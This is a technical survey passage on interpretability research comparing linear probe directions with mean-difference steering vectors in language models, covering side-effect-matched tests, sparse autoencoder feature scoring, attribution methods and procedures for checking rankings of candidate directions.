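In an example with two-dimensional activations, $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.25)$, $\Delta\mu = (2, 0.5)$ and an output gradient of $(1, 0)$, the discriminant is proportional to $(0.5, 2)$.

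| Direction | Unit vector | AUROC | Slope of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Mean difference | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The discriminant detects the concept better because it relies mostly on the second entry, where the gap between the classes is small but the noise is small too. But the output depends only on the first entry, so the discriminant steers only a quarter as strongly per unit of length.

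If the gradient were $(0, 1)$, the discriminant would steer four times as strongly as the mean difference, so the algebra alone is no reason to prefer the mean difference.

Steering along a probe direction can even push the behaviour the wrong way. Suppose that only the first entry carries the concept, with $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, and that the two entries each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between them. The discriminant is proportional to $(1, -0.9)$, because subtracting the second entry cancels noise that the two share. It has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the mean difference. But if the output gradient is $(1, 2)$, the mean difference has a slope of 1, while the discriminant, scaled to unit length, has a slope of −0.59.

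There is still a reason to expect the mean difference to steer better. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all activations, with both classes pooled, gives a multiple of $\Delta\mu$. The discriminant weights the activation's entries to detect the concept, whereas $\Delta\mu$ is the average change in the activation when the concept is present. During training, later layers learned to use activations that shift in this way. Steering along $\Delta\mu$ imitates the shift, so those layers plausibly respond to it, although they may use only part of it.

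### Why the units of the activation matter

Probe weights and steering vectors also change differently when the activations are rescaled. If we divide one entry of the activation by 10, we have to divide the same entry of the steering vector $v$ by 10 to keep its effect the same, but multiply that entry of the probe weights $w$ by 10 to keep the probe's score the same. The gradient $g$ changes in the same way as the weights, so $g \cdot v$ doesn't depend on the units, but $g \cdot w$ does.

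This matters because researchers often standardise activations before training a probe. In the first example, dividing each entry by its within-class standard deviation makes both the discriminant and the mean difference proportional to $(1, 1)$. Converting $(1, 1)$ back to the original units gives $(2, 0.5)$, the mean difference, if we treat it as a push, and $(0.5, 2)$, the discriminant, if we treat it as weights. Gao and colleagues use the weights conversion, which preserves the probe's score but not the push.

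*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows the difference between probe and steering directions by moving directions between models. The researchers fitted linear maps between the activations of three models, using text unrelated to the concepts. To move from one model to another, a steering vector goes through the map from the first model to the second, while probe weights go through the transpose of the map from the second to the first. When the researchers moved Gemma's mean differences into Llama and Qwen by the steering rule, the vectors had 62–81% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. When they used the probe rule, the effect was between −13% and 7%.

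When the researchers moved each type of direction by its own rule, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The probes kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. However, an AUROC close to 1 doesn't reflect all of the loss, and when the researchers compared the separation $d'$ instead, the probes kept the larger share in 9 cases.

### Comparing directions with equal side effects

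The same study also provides the most direct comparison of detection and steering within a model. It covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. Instead of testing only a probe and a mean difference, it tests a family of directions between them:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. $\Sigma$ has thousands of rows, and the researchers estimated it from fewer examples than that, so it has no inverse without some regularisation. They tried 13 values of $\lambda$, from a thousandth to a thousand times the average within-class variance $\tau$, and also the mean difference itself. They computed these directions from a formula rather than by training a classifier. A logistic probe trained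 on few examples with little regularisation can point in a different direction.

Two directions of equal length may disturb the model by different amounts, so the researchers adjusted the strength of each until it changed the next-token distribution on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same average KL divergence. Let $G$ be the average over those sentences of the matrix that *FishBack* uses for this divergence. As in *FishBack*, the best steering direction for small pushes is $G^{-1}g$, while the best detector is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Even if the gradient $g$ is parallel to the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, another direction may steer better for the same side effect.

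For truthfulness, the researchers measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they added "Overall, the experience was" to the end of a partial restaurant or shop review and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

The best detectors had $\lambda$ between $\tau$ and $3\tau$ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a worse detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction had $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which made it closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

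The researchers repeated the test at ten layers in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The two ranges of best directions could overlap and still count as separated, but in 55 combinations they didn't overlap at all.

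The direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21% of the mean difference's steering effect on Llama, 25% on Qwen and 64% on Gemma. The mean difference still steered Gemma, even though its AUROC for detecting truthfulness there was only 0.60.

These pushes were short. On Llama and Qwen, the push along the mean difference was a tenth as long as the activation, and on Gemma it was a hundredth. The study compares directions at strengths where a first-order estimate has a reasonable chance of working, and the comparison could change at the much larger strengths researchers often use. The study also measures log-probabilities, so a direction could raise the score for truthfulness without changing which answer the model gives.

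### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99–111% of its effect. The best intermediate direction, chosen on half of the test data, had 27–56% more effect than the mean difference on the other half.

Much of this exception came from training the probe on different text from the steering prompts. The researchers trained the probe on the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they trained the probe on the steering prompts in a control experiment, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared on Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% on Qwen.

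The table gives the effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is the best detector or close to it, as a fraction of the effect of the mean difference. The prediction is for the original texts.

| Concept and model | Predicted | Measured | Measured with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
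| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the results for sentiment are much closer to those for truthfulness. But the truthfulness result on Gemma reverses, and the probe direction now steers better than the mean difference. For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. The ratio therefore rose because the mean difference became weaker, not because the probe direction became stronger. In all six combinations, the best directions for detection and for steering still came from different parts of the family.

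The predictions assume that a push affects the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. The predicted ratio is the cosine between the probe direction and the mean difference, multiplied by how many times as hard we can push along the probe direction within the side-effect limit as along the mean difference. Near the best detector, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 and the pushes were 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. A cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.3 times as hard give a predicted ratio of 0.33.

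This assumes that the output gradient is parallel to the mean difference. The predicted region of the family was the right one for steering in all six combinations, but the individual values show where the assumption fails. For sentiment on Qwen, for instance, the direction at $100\tau$ had 1.51 times the mean difference's effect, compared with a predicted 1.19, so the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must have helped. On Gemma, much of the mean difference seems to lie along directions that neither detect the concept nor change the behaviour, which lowers every cosine. The researchers didn't compute the gradient itself, so these errors are weak evidence of how well an estimate using the actual gradient would do.

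The difference between the two directions was less clear for a third concept, "unknown". The researchers steered the models towards it using the mean difference between questions on which none of six attempts was correct and those on which at least one was. They measured how often the model switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" on questions where its wrong answers had varied. The mean difference raised this rate by 44 percentage points on Llama, 30 on Qwen and 18 on Gemma, and the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18, so the probe was clearly worse only on Llama. The best detectors for this concept had $\lambda$ between $3\tau$ and $32\tau$, so they were already closer to the mean difference.

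### Other tests of detection against steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared detection and steering on a much wider range of concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that failed on any of them scored poorly.

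Mean differences were among the best detectors in this benchmark. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that the trained probe detected concepts about as well as the mean difference but had different effects when used for steering. Equal detection therefore doesn't imply equal steering. The mean difference may have detected concepts better in this benchmark than in the later study because Wu and colleagues kept the highest score of any token in a text, whereas the later study used only the last token.

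Sparse autoencoders use one vector to detect a feature and another to write it, yet they did worse than mean differences on both detection and steering. ReFT-r1 was competitive on both with a single vector, which Wu and colleagues trained to detect the concept and to make text containing it more likely. One direction can therefore serve for both detection and steering if the training objective includes both.

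The mean difference can fail too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On logic questions, a probe that used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be correct. Steering with related directions from older probes on the same model didn't make the answers more accurate.

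Kirin tried seven ways of choosing the steering direction: the probe's weights, a rescaled version of them, the gradient of a probe's score, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small trained adapters. None produced a consistent change in success on held-out questions, although the outputs did change. One adapter raised the reward during its training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests were small, and the seven choices weren't fully independent, since the gradient of a linear probe's score is the probe's weights.

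"Correct" may also be an unusually hard concept to steer towards. The correct answer differs from question to question, so the gradients towards it may point in different directions and nearly cancel when averaged. A probe can detect signs of successful reasoning, such as an early decision, even if no single steering vector produces the right answer. Kirin suggests a related explanation, that nothing in training tied these directions to the outcome.

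### Does probe accuracy identify the right layer?

The layer tests in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* give little support for the idea that a probe can help choose where to steer even if its weights make a poor steering vector. For truthfulness on Llama, the best AUROC was nearly the same at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937), but the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011. Layer 4 had an AUROC of 0.886, even though steering there had no useful effect. The limit on side effects varied between layers, but it was looser at layer 28 than at layer 4, so a tighter limit doesn't explain the weak steering near the output.

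Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested the idea on three speech-recognition models in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They tried to reduce these errors by using both mean differences and probe weights to push a group's activations towards those of a group with fewer errors.

In some settings, layers with more accurate probes were also better for steering. For age groups in the HuBERT model, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.64. The probe was most accurate at layer 13, and steering worked best at layer 12. For male and female speakers in Whisper, the correlation was close to zero with mean differences and −0.29 with probe weights. With mean differences, the probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. Probe accuracy can therefore narrow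 the search for some models and concepts, but these results give no way to tell in advance which ones.

Moving activations across a probe's boundary was also a poor sign that steering had worked. After steering along a probe's weights in Wav2Vec2, the next layer's probe classified 99.87% of male speakers' clips as female, up from 8.09%. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. The later layers removed nearly all of the shift, and by the last layer 40.56% of the clips were classified as female, compared with 39.67% without steering.

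The largest improvement was a drop of 0.68 percentage points in the error rate, based on only 36 clips. It came from a setting where the probe shifted much less, from 2.78% to 47.22%. Bourrel and colleagues selected these settings after a wider search, so even these small improvements may be overstated.

### Evidence that stronger probes matter

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about probes. They studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. In eight models, they computed the mean difference between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They called a direction usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70.

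They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer in three models and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, and Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. Three results are too few to establish this, and the effects don't follow the order of the AUROCs, since the direction with the lowest AUROC did better than the middle one. The difference between the two Qwen models is 2.7 points, about the size of its standard error, so the data don't show that removal worked better in the larger model.

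The Llama result differs from the Qwen2.5-7B result by more than chance would easily explain. But the models come from different families, and the software used for the removal made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of cases, with or without the intervention. Qwen2.5-14B passed the threshold with an AUROC of 0.720 and could have been a fourth test, but the researchers didn't run it because of their spending limit.

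The experiment also differs from a direct comparison of probe and steering directions in two ways. It compares three mean-difference directions across models, rather than a good and a poor detector in the same model, and it removes the direction instead of adding it. Removing a unit vector $v$ at a single layer has a first-order effect of $-(v \cdot h)(g \cdot v)$, which depends on how much of $v$ the activation already contains. The first-order effect of adding $\alpha v$ depends only on the slope $g \cdot v$ and the chosen strength $\alpha$, so a direction could have little effect when removed and still steer well.

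The results give a reason to distrust statistical significance as a test of causal relevance. The Qwen2.5-1.5B direction detected capitulation better than its chance threshold, but removing it had no detectable effect. Requiring an AUROC of at least 0.70 isn't a safe way to choose steering directions either. It would have rejected Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness, which had an AUROC of 0.60 but still changed the model's preference for the correct answer.

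## How well do cheap scores rank candidate directions, and how should a ranking be checked?

A researcher picking the best few directions from a long list needs estimates that rank them correctly, even if the estimated sizes are wrong. Let $c_i$ be the measured effect of direction $i$ divided by its gradient estimate. If this ratio is 0.4 for every direction, all the sizes are wrong but the ranking is correct. The ratios can also differ somewhat without changing the ranking. If A's estimate is twice B's and both effects are positive, their order is reversed only if B's ratio is more than twice A's.

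The ratios depend on the steering strength, so directions can change rank as the strength increases. In an invented example with three directions, A has a slope of 1.0 and a curvature of −0.2, B has a slope of 0.6 and no curvature, and C has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of −0.1.

| Strength | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
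| 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The gradient ranks them A, B, C at every strength, because the strength multiplies all three estimates equally. That order is right at strength 2 and wrong at strength 6. A and C keep their order throughout because their curvatures are the same fraction of their slopes, so their responses bend by the same factor. To second order, two directions with slopes $g_A$ and $g_B$ and curvatures $H_A$ and $H_B$ cross at

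$$\alpha = \frac{2(g_A - g_B)}{H_B - H_A}$$

which is 4 for A and B. If the formula gives a negative number, they don't cross at any positive strength.

With thousands of candidates, some pairs will swap, and the question is how many. For directions with positive estimates and effects, taking logarithms separates the estimate from its error:

$$\log E_i = \log(\alpha g_i) + \log c_i$$

If the two terms on the right vary independently, with standard deviations $s_g$ and $s_c$, the correlation between the logarithms of estimate and effect is $s_g/\sqrt{s_g^2 + s_c^2}$. With $s_g = 1$ and $s_c = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.89. A ranking can therefore be good even if individual estimates are often wrong by half, as long as the estimates vary much more than the errors.

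### Input scores and output scores

Sparse autoencoders supply long lists of candidate directions, since an autoencoder for a single layer often has 16,384 features or more. Researchers usually choose features by looking at the texts that activate them most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether this method finds features that steer well. They used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens with the highest logits for each feature's direction, then computed two scores from this list.

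The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in the list, and it can be computed from stored activations alone. To compute the output score, the researchers ran the model on the prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by 10 times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt. They then recorded the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, with a small correction for its rank. The output score is a short steering experiment at high strength, so scoring a whole dictionary takes one steered run per feature.

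The two scores rarely agree. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature at layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steered with each one on 50 prompts, and counted the listed tokens in each text. The average count was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain.

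Part of the improvement comes from depth, because high output scores occur mainly in late layers. Keeping only the late layers, without using the score, produced roughly a third of the total gain, raising the average to about 0.8. The output score accounts for the rest. The test also favours the score, because the same 20 tokens define both the score and the measure of success.

Arad and colleagues also report a two- to threefold improvement on AXBENCH, where sparse autoencoders had done poorly, but this compares their filtered features with the benchmark's published results. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also appears to drop every concept whose feature fails the threshold, while the published averages for competing methods cover all concepts. The result therefore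 supports using the output score to discard weak features, but it is weaker evidence about how sparse autoencoders compare with other methods.

### Attribution scores on 116 features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores, which require no intervention on the model, with the measured effects of steering. They used film reviews, GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained probes to predict a review's sentiment from the features' activity, then divided each prediction among the features by three methods: a gradient at a single point, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features. Finally, they steered with each of 116 features and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit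 of "awful".

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small neural network, single gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the correlations of 0.25 and above stayed significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. For the neural network, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the steering effects. Agreement between the scores is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, since all three methods explain the same probe and its mistakes affect them all.

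These numbers look damning for gradients, but the study didn't test the gradient estimate $\alpha\,\nabla m \cdot v$. Its gradients are those of a probe's prediction, not of the model's logits. The near-zero correlations with the signed effect also have a simpler explanation. For a linear probe, all three methods give feature $j$ the average score

$$w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's average activity on 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ its average on 100 background sentences. Both samples come from a random split of the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to a coin toss. Multiplying the weight by it destroys the information about direction that the weight alone contains.

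The correlation with size may be partly an artefact too. Features with large activity tend to have large differences between the samples, and the researchers also pushed those features further.

Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of an effect better than averaged scores did. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this by setting features to zero instead of steering with them. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's own linear-probe scores correlated with the signed effects at 0.14, which is still too weak to choose the sign of a steering intervention. The averaged scores correlated at −0.31, though they predicted the size of the effect slightly better, at 0.29 against 0.20.

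### Predicting steering from the dictionary alone

A score computed only from the angles between a dictionary's directions would take even less compute, because it needs neither a prompt nor a run of the model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. Its main measure, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The paper correlates this density with the lowest steering strength, on a grid up to 20, at which the feature raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. A negative correlation means that features in denser regions need less strength.

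| Model and layer | Features | Correlation, all features | Correlation, responsive features | AUROC, easy against hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 100 | −0.206 | −0.288 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20, larger dictionary | 100 | −0.394 | −0.435 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 100 | −0.222 | −0.512 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 75 | −0.523 | −0.546 | 0.822 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 100 | −0.258 | −0.327 | 0.723 |
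| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 113 | 0.275 | 0.01 | – |

Responsive features are those that reached the 10-point rise at some strength, and easy features are those that reached it at a strength of 3 or less. The headline figure of −0.546 is the best of these results. The column for all features is more useful, because someone choosing features doesn't yet know which will respond. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the correlation falls by more than half when the 27 unresponsive features are included.

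On Qwen3-8B, neighbour density did not predict the order of the 98 responsive features. Khan and colleagues conclude that it still predicts whether a feature responds at all. But the correlation over all 113 features is positive, so crowded features were less likely to respond, and the rule from Gemma would have ranked them first.

The paper's main result may arise because crowded regions of these dictionaries contain many directions related to refusal. The neighbours of easy features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard features. This explanation is more likely than the paper's suggestion that a push along a crowded feature also recruits that feature's neighbours. The neighbours are entries in the dictionary, and the push adds only $\alpha v$ to the activation, so its effect would be the same if the autoencoder had learned no neighbours.

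In one comparison relevant to local estimates, Khan and colleagues used the change in refusal rate at strength 1 to predict the strength each feature in the larger Gemma-2-2B dictionary would need. The correlation was −0.339, weaker than the −0.435 for neighbour density. However, a refusal rate over 100 prompts is a coarse measure, and a small push may change no answers even if it shifts the underlying logits. The gradient of a logit difference would reflect those shifts, but the study didn't include one.

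The researchers also filtered the features before the test, keeping the 300 whose activity differed most between harmful and neutral prompts and then dropping any that barely changed the output when steered. The correlations may therefore not hold across a whole dictionary.

### Agreement among the training examples

The training data for a mean-difference vector can help predict how reliably it will steer. Each pair of training texts gives one activation difference $\delta_i$, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the differences agree by their mean cosine similarity with $s$. The study used 36 sets of two-choice questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training each vector on 250 pairs and scoring it by the logit difference between the two answers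 on 500 other questions. On sets where the differences agreed more, steering had a larger average effect and shifted the logit difference the wrong way on fewer questions.

The link with effect size is partly a matter of length. If every $\delta_i$ has length 1, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert} = \frac{s \cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert} = \lVert s\rVert$$

so the agreement is exactly the length of the steering vector. Differences that point in many directions cancel, and the resulting vector gives a shorter push at the same strength. Braun's thesis adds that the individual differences were also longer in the more steerable datasets. The link with wrong-way questions is better evidence, since to first order a longer push doesn't change the sign of an effect.

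Agreement is useful for comparing datasets but not for comparing ways of writing the training prompts. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, and ten pairs were enough to determine the direction for most datasets, but steering worked no better. The added text probably shifts every activation in a similar way, which raises the agreement even if that shift has little to do with the behaviour.

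### How an average hides inputs that move the wrong way

On about a third of the questions across all 36 datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer, although the average effect was positive. The share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern on 40 datasets. For each question, they fitted a line to the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, almost half of the lines sloped downwards. Some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes, one of them negative.

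One cause is that a vector can pick up a preference for an answer word along with the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour adds 0.5 to the logit difference between the intended answer and the other one, and the word preference adds 1.0 to "Yes" over "No". The logit difference then rises by 1.5 on questions where "Yes" is intended and falls by 0.5 where "No" is intended. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the average effect is 0.5, even though steering lowers the logit difference on half of the questions.

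Tan and colleagues found such biases, towards "Yes" or "No" and towards option A or B, even though they had balanced the answers in the training data. The biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Splitting the results by answer word is therefore a quick way to detect a vector that promotes a word instead of a behaviour.

If the gradient slopes on individual prompts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share with the wrong sign is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A third of the slopes have the wrong sign when $\sigma$ is 2.3 times $\mu$, and 3% do when $\sigma$ is about half of $\mu$. A researcher who keeps every prompt's gradient can compute this share for each candidate before steering with any of them. Neither study computed gradients,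 so we don't yet know how well the predicted share would match the measured one.

A share near 50% can mean that the vector has strong opposite effects on two groups of prompts, or that it has hardly any effect and the signs are arbitrary. The sizes of the individual effects distinguish the two cases.

### A procedure for checking a ranking

The following test covers one layer, with 16,384 features, 6 strengths and 50 prompts.

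1. Scale the features to a common length and rank them by average slope, using one set of 50 prompts. This takes 50 forward and 50 backward runs.
2. Take the top 30 features and draw another 20 at random from the rest.
3. Steer with these 50 features at all six strengths on 50 new prompts. New prompts matter because the top features owe part of their position to quirks of the prompts that ranked them.
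4. Steer with about ten random vectors of the same length.
5. Measure the side effects of each push on unrelated text, and compare the features at strengths where those side effects are equal.
6. Report the ranking at each strength, the share of features with the wrong sign, and the share of prompts that each feature moves the wrong way.

The random vectors show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all, and they also test the linear approximation. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 entries per activation, a random vector typically has a slope about 1/48 as large as that of the best possible vector of the same length. If random vectors change the score by much more than this slope predicts, the push is too large for slopes to be a good guide.

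If the candidates come from several layers, the researcher should rank them and compute the correlations within each layer. Otherwise, a score that merely rises with depth will seem to predict steering success, since both output scores and steering success tend to be higher in late layers. A fair baseline is to pick features at random from the best layer.

The table gives the number of runs, counting a backward run as two forward runs.

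| Step | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with every feature | 16,384 × 6 × 50 | 4,915,200 |
| Screen by gradient | 50 × 3 | 150 |
| Steer with 50 features | 50 × 6 × 50 | 15,000 |
| Steer with 10 random vectors | 10 × 6 × 50 | 3,000 |

Screening and then testing 50 features takes about 15,000 runs, or 0.3% of the full search. Measuring side effects on 50 unrelated texts would add another 15,000.

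### How many good features did the screening miss?

The most useful measure of a screening method is its recall among the top $k$, which is the share of the $k$ features with the largest measured effects that appear on the method's shortlist. To compute it, a researcher also has to measure the effects of features outside the shortlist, because the method may have missed some of the top $k$.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give some evidence that such misses occur. They built steering vectors from the 100 features whose behavior differed most between contrasting texts. They then made 32 mixed sets, each time replacing the lower half of the original set with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. A few of the 32 would probably do so by luck, but the result does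 suggest that ranks near the cut-off mean little. The scores measure how features respond to text rather than how they affect the output, so the result doesn't carry over directly to gradients.

Twenty random features are enough to reveal a badly broken ranking, but they say little about recall. Suppose none of the 20 steers as well as the weakest useful feature on the shortlist. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of the untested features could still do so, which is about 2,300 features. With 1,000 random features, the limit falls to about 50. Testing 1,000 features at one strength on 50 prompts takes 50,000 runs, still only 1% of the full search. (The bound on missed effects from Kramár and colleagues serves the same purpose for attribution patching.)

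The researcher can also use the same 1,000 features to estimate recall directly, by counting how many of the 50 with the largest measured effects are also among the 50 with the highest gradient estimates. Choosing 50 features at random would find 5% of the best 50 on average. This test measures recall for the top 5% of features, and recall for the top 0.3% may differ.

### Why testing only the top features distorts the correlation

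Many studies compare scores with measured effects on a shortlist selected by those same scores. The correlation on such a list is usually lower than the correlation across all candidates. In the example at the start of this section, the logarithms of the estimates had a standard deviation of 1, those of the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation was 0.89. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation among the top 50 of 16,384 is only 0.28. The errors stay the same size, so the correlation drops to 0.49. The screening has still found strong features, but the shortlist contains no weak ones to compare them with.

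Xie and Al-Moubayed mention this problem and therefore also tested all 116 of their filtered features. Their results on 20 features at a time varied too much to support a conclusion, as expected with so few. When there is no true relationship, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.23 for 20 features, 0.14 for 50 and 0.09 for 116.

Pooling the shortlist with a random sample without weighting creates the opposite distortion. The pooled sample contains many extreme features and few middling ones, so the correlation is too high. Weighting each feature by the number of features it represents corrects this. With 30 top features and 20 random ones, each top feature counts once and each random feature counts about 818 times. The weighted correlation then describes the whole dictionary, but it depends almost entirely on the 20 random features. Much of it also reflects the order of features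 that nobody would use, because most features in a large dictionary have little effect on any given behaviour.

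## Do next-token estimates predict what the model writes, and the side effects?

Researchers mostly check local estimates against next-token scores, such as the logit difference between two answers. Braun notes that most evaluations of steering use multiple-choice questions and calls for measures that cover generated text. People usually steer a model to change a whole answer, which can run to hundreds of tokens, and an estimate that is accurate for the first token can predict the rest poorly.

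### How small changes add up over a text

Suppose that at every token the model has a 2% chance of turning to the subject of weddings, and that steering raises this chance $p$ to 5%. The chance that weddings come up within $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Over 20 tokens, it rises from 33% to 64%, so 3 percentage points per token become 31 points for the text.

Linear extrapolation gives the wrong effect size even if the per-token change is known exactly. At $p = 2\%$, the linear estimate adds 13.6 points to the 20-token chance for each extra point per token, so 3 extra points would add 41 and bring the total to 74%. The effect also depends on text length. Over 200 tokens, weddings come up 98% of the time without steering, so steering can add less than 2 points.

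The formula assumes the same chance at every token, but each token the model writes changes the context for the next. Suppose the model has a 2% chance per token of starting to write about weddings and, once it has started, a 10% chance per token of leaving the subject. In a long text, weddings then take up 2/(2 + 10), or 17%, of the tokens. Vector A raises the chance of starting from 2% to 5%, which brings the share to 33%. Vector B only halves the chance of leaving, which brings the share to 29%. B's slope is zero if the gradient is taken at the end of the prompt, because the model hasn't mentioned weddings yet.

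The push also acts at many positions, including those in the answer. A gradient computed on the prompt alone leaves out the answer positions because the model hasn't written them yet. The usable strength also depends on which positions are steered. In tests on Gemma, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used steering factors of up to 50 on the last prompt token or on all output tokens, but only up to 5 on all prompt tokens and up to 3 on all tokens.

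Later tokens can attend to steered activations at earlier positions, so steering even a few tokens can have a lasting effect. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 1% of tokens. This reduced the share of sixth to tenth paragraphs that began with doubt from 41.8% to 0.4%. The effect didn't fade over long answers, and a random vector of the same length didn't reproduce it.

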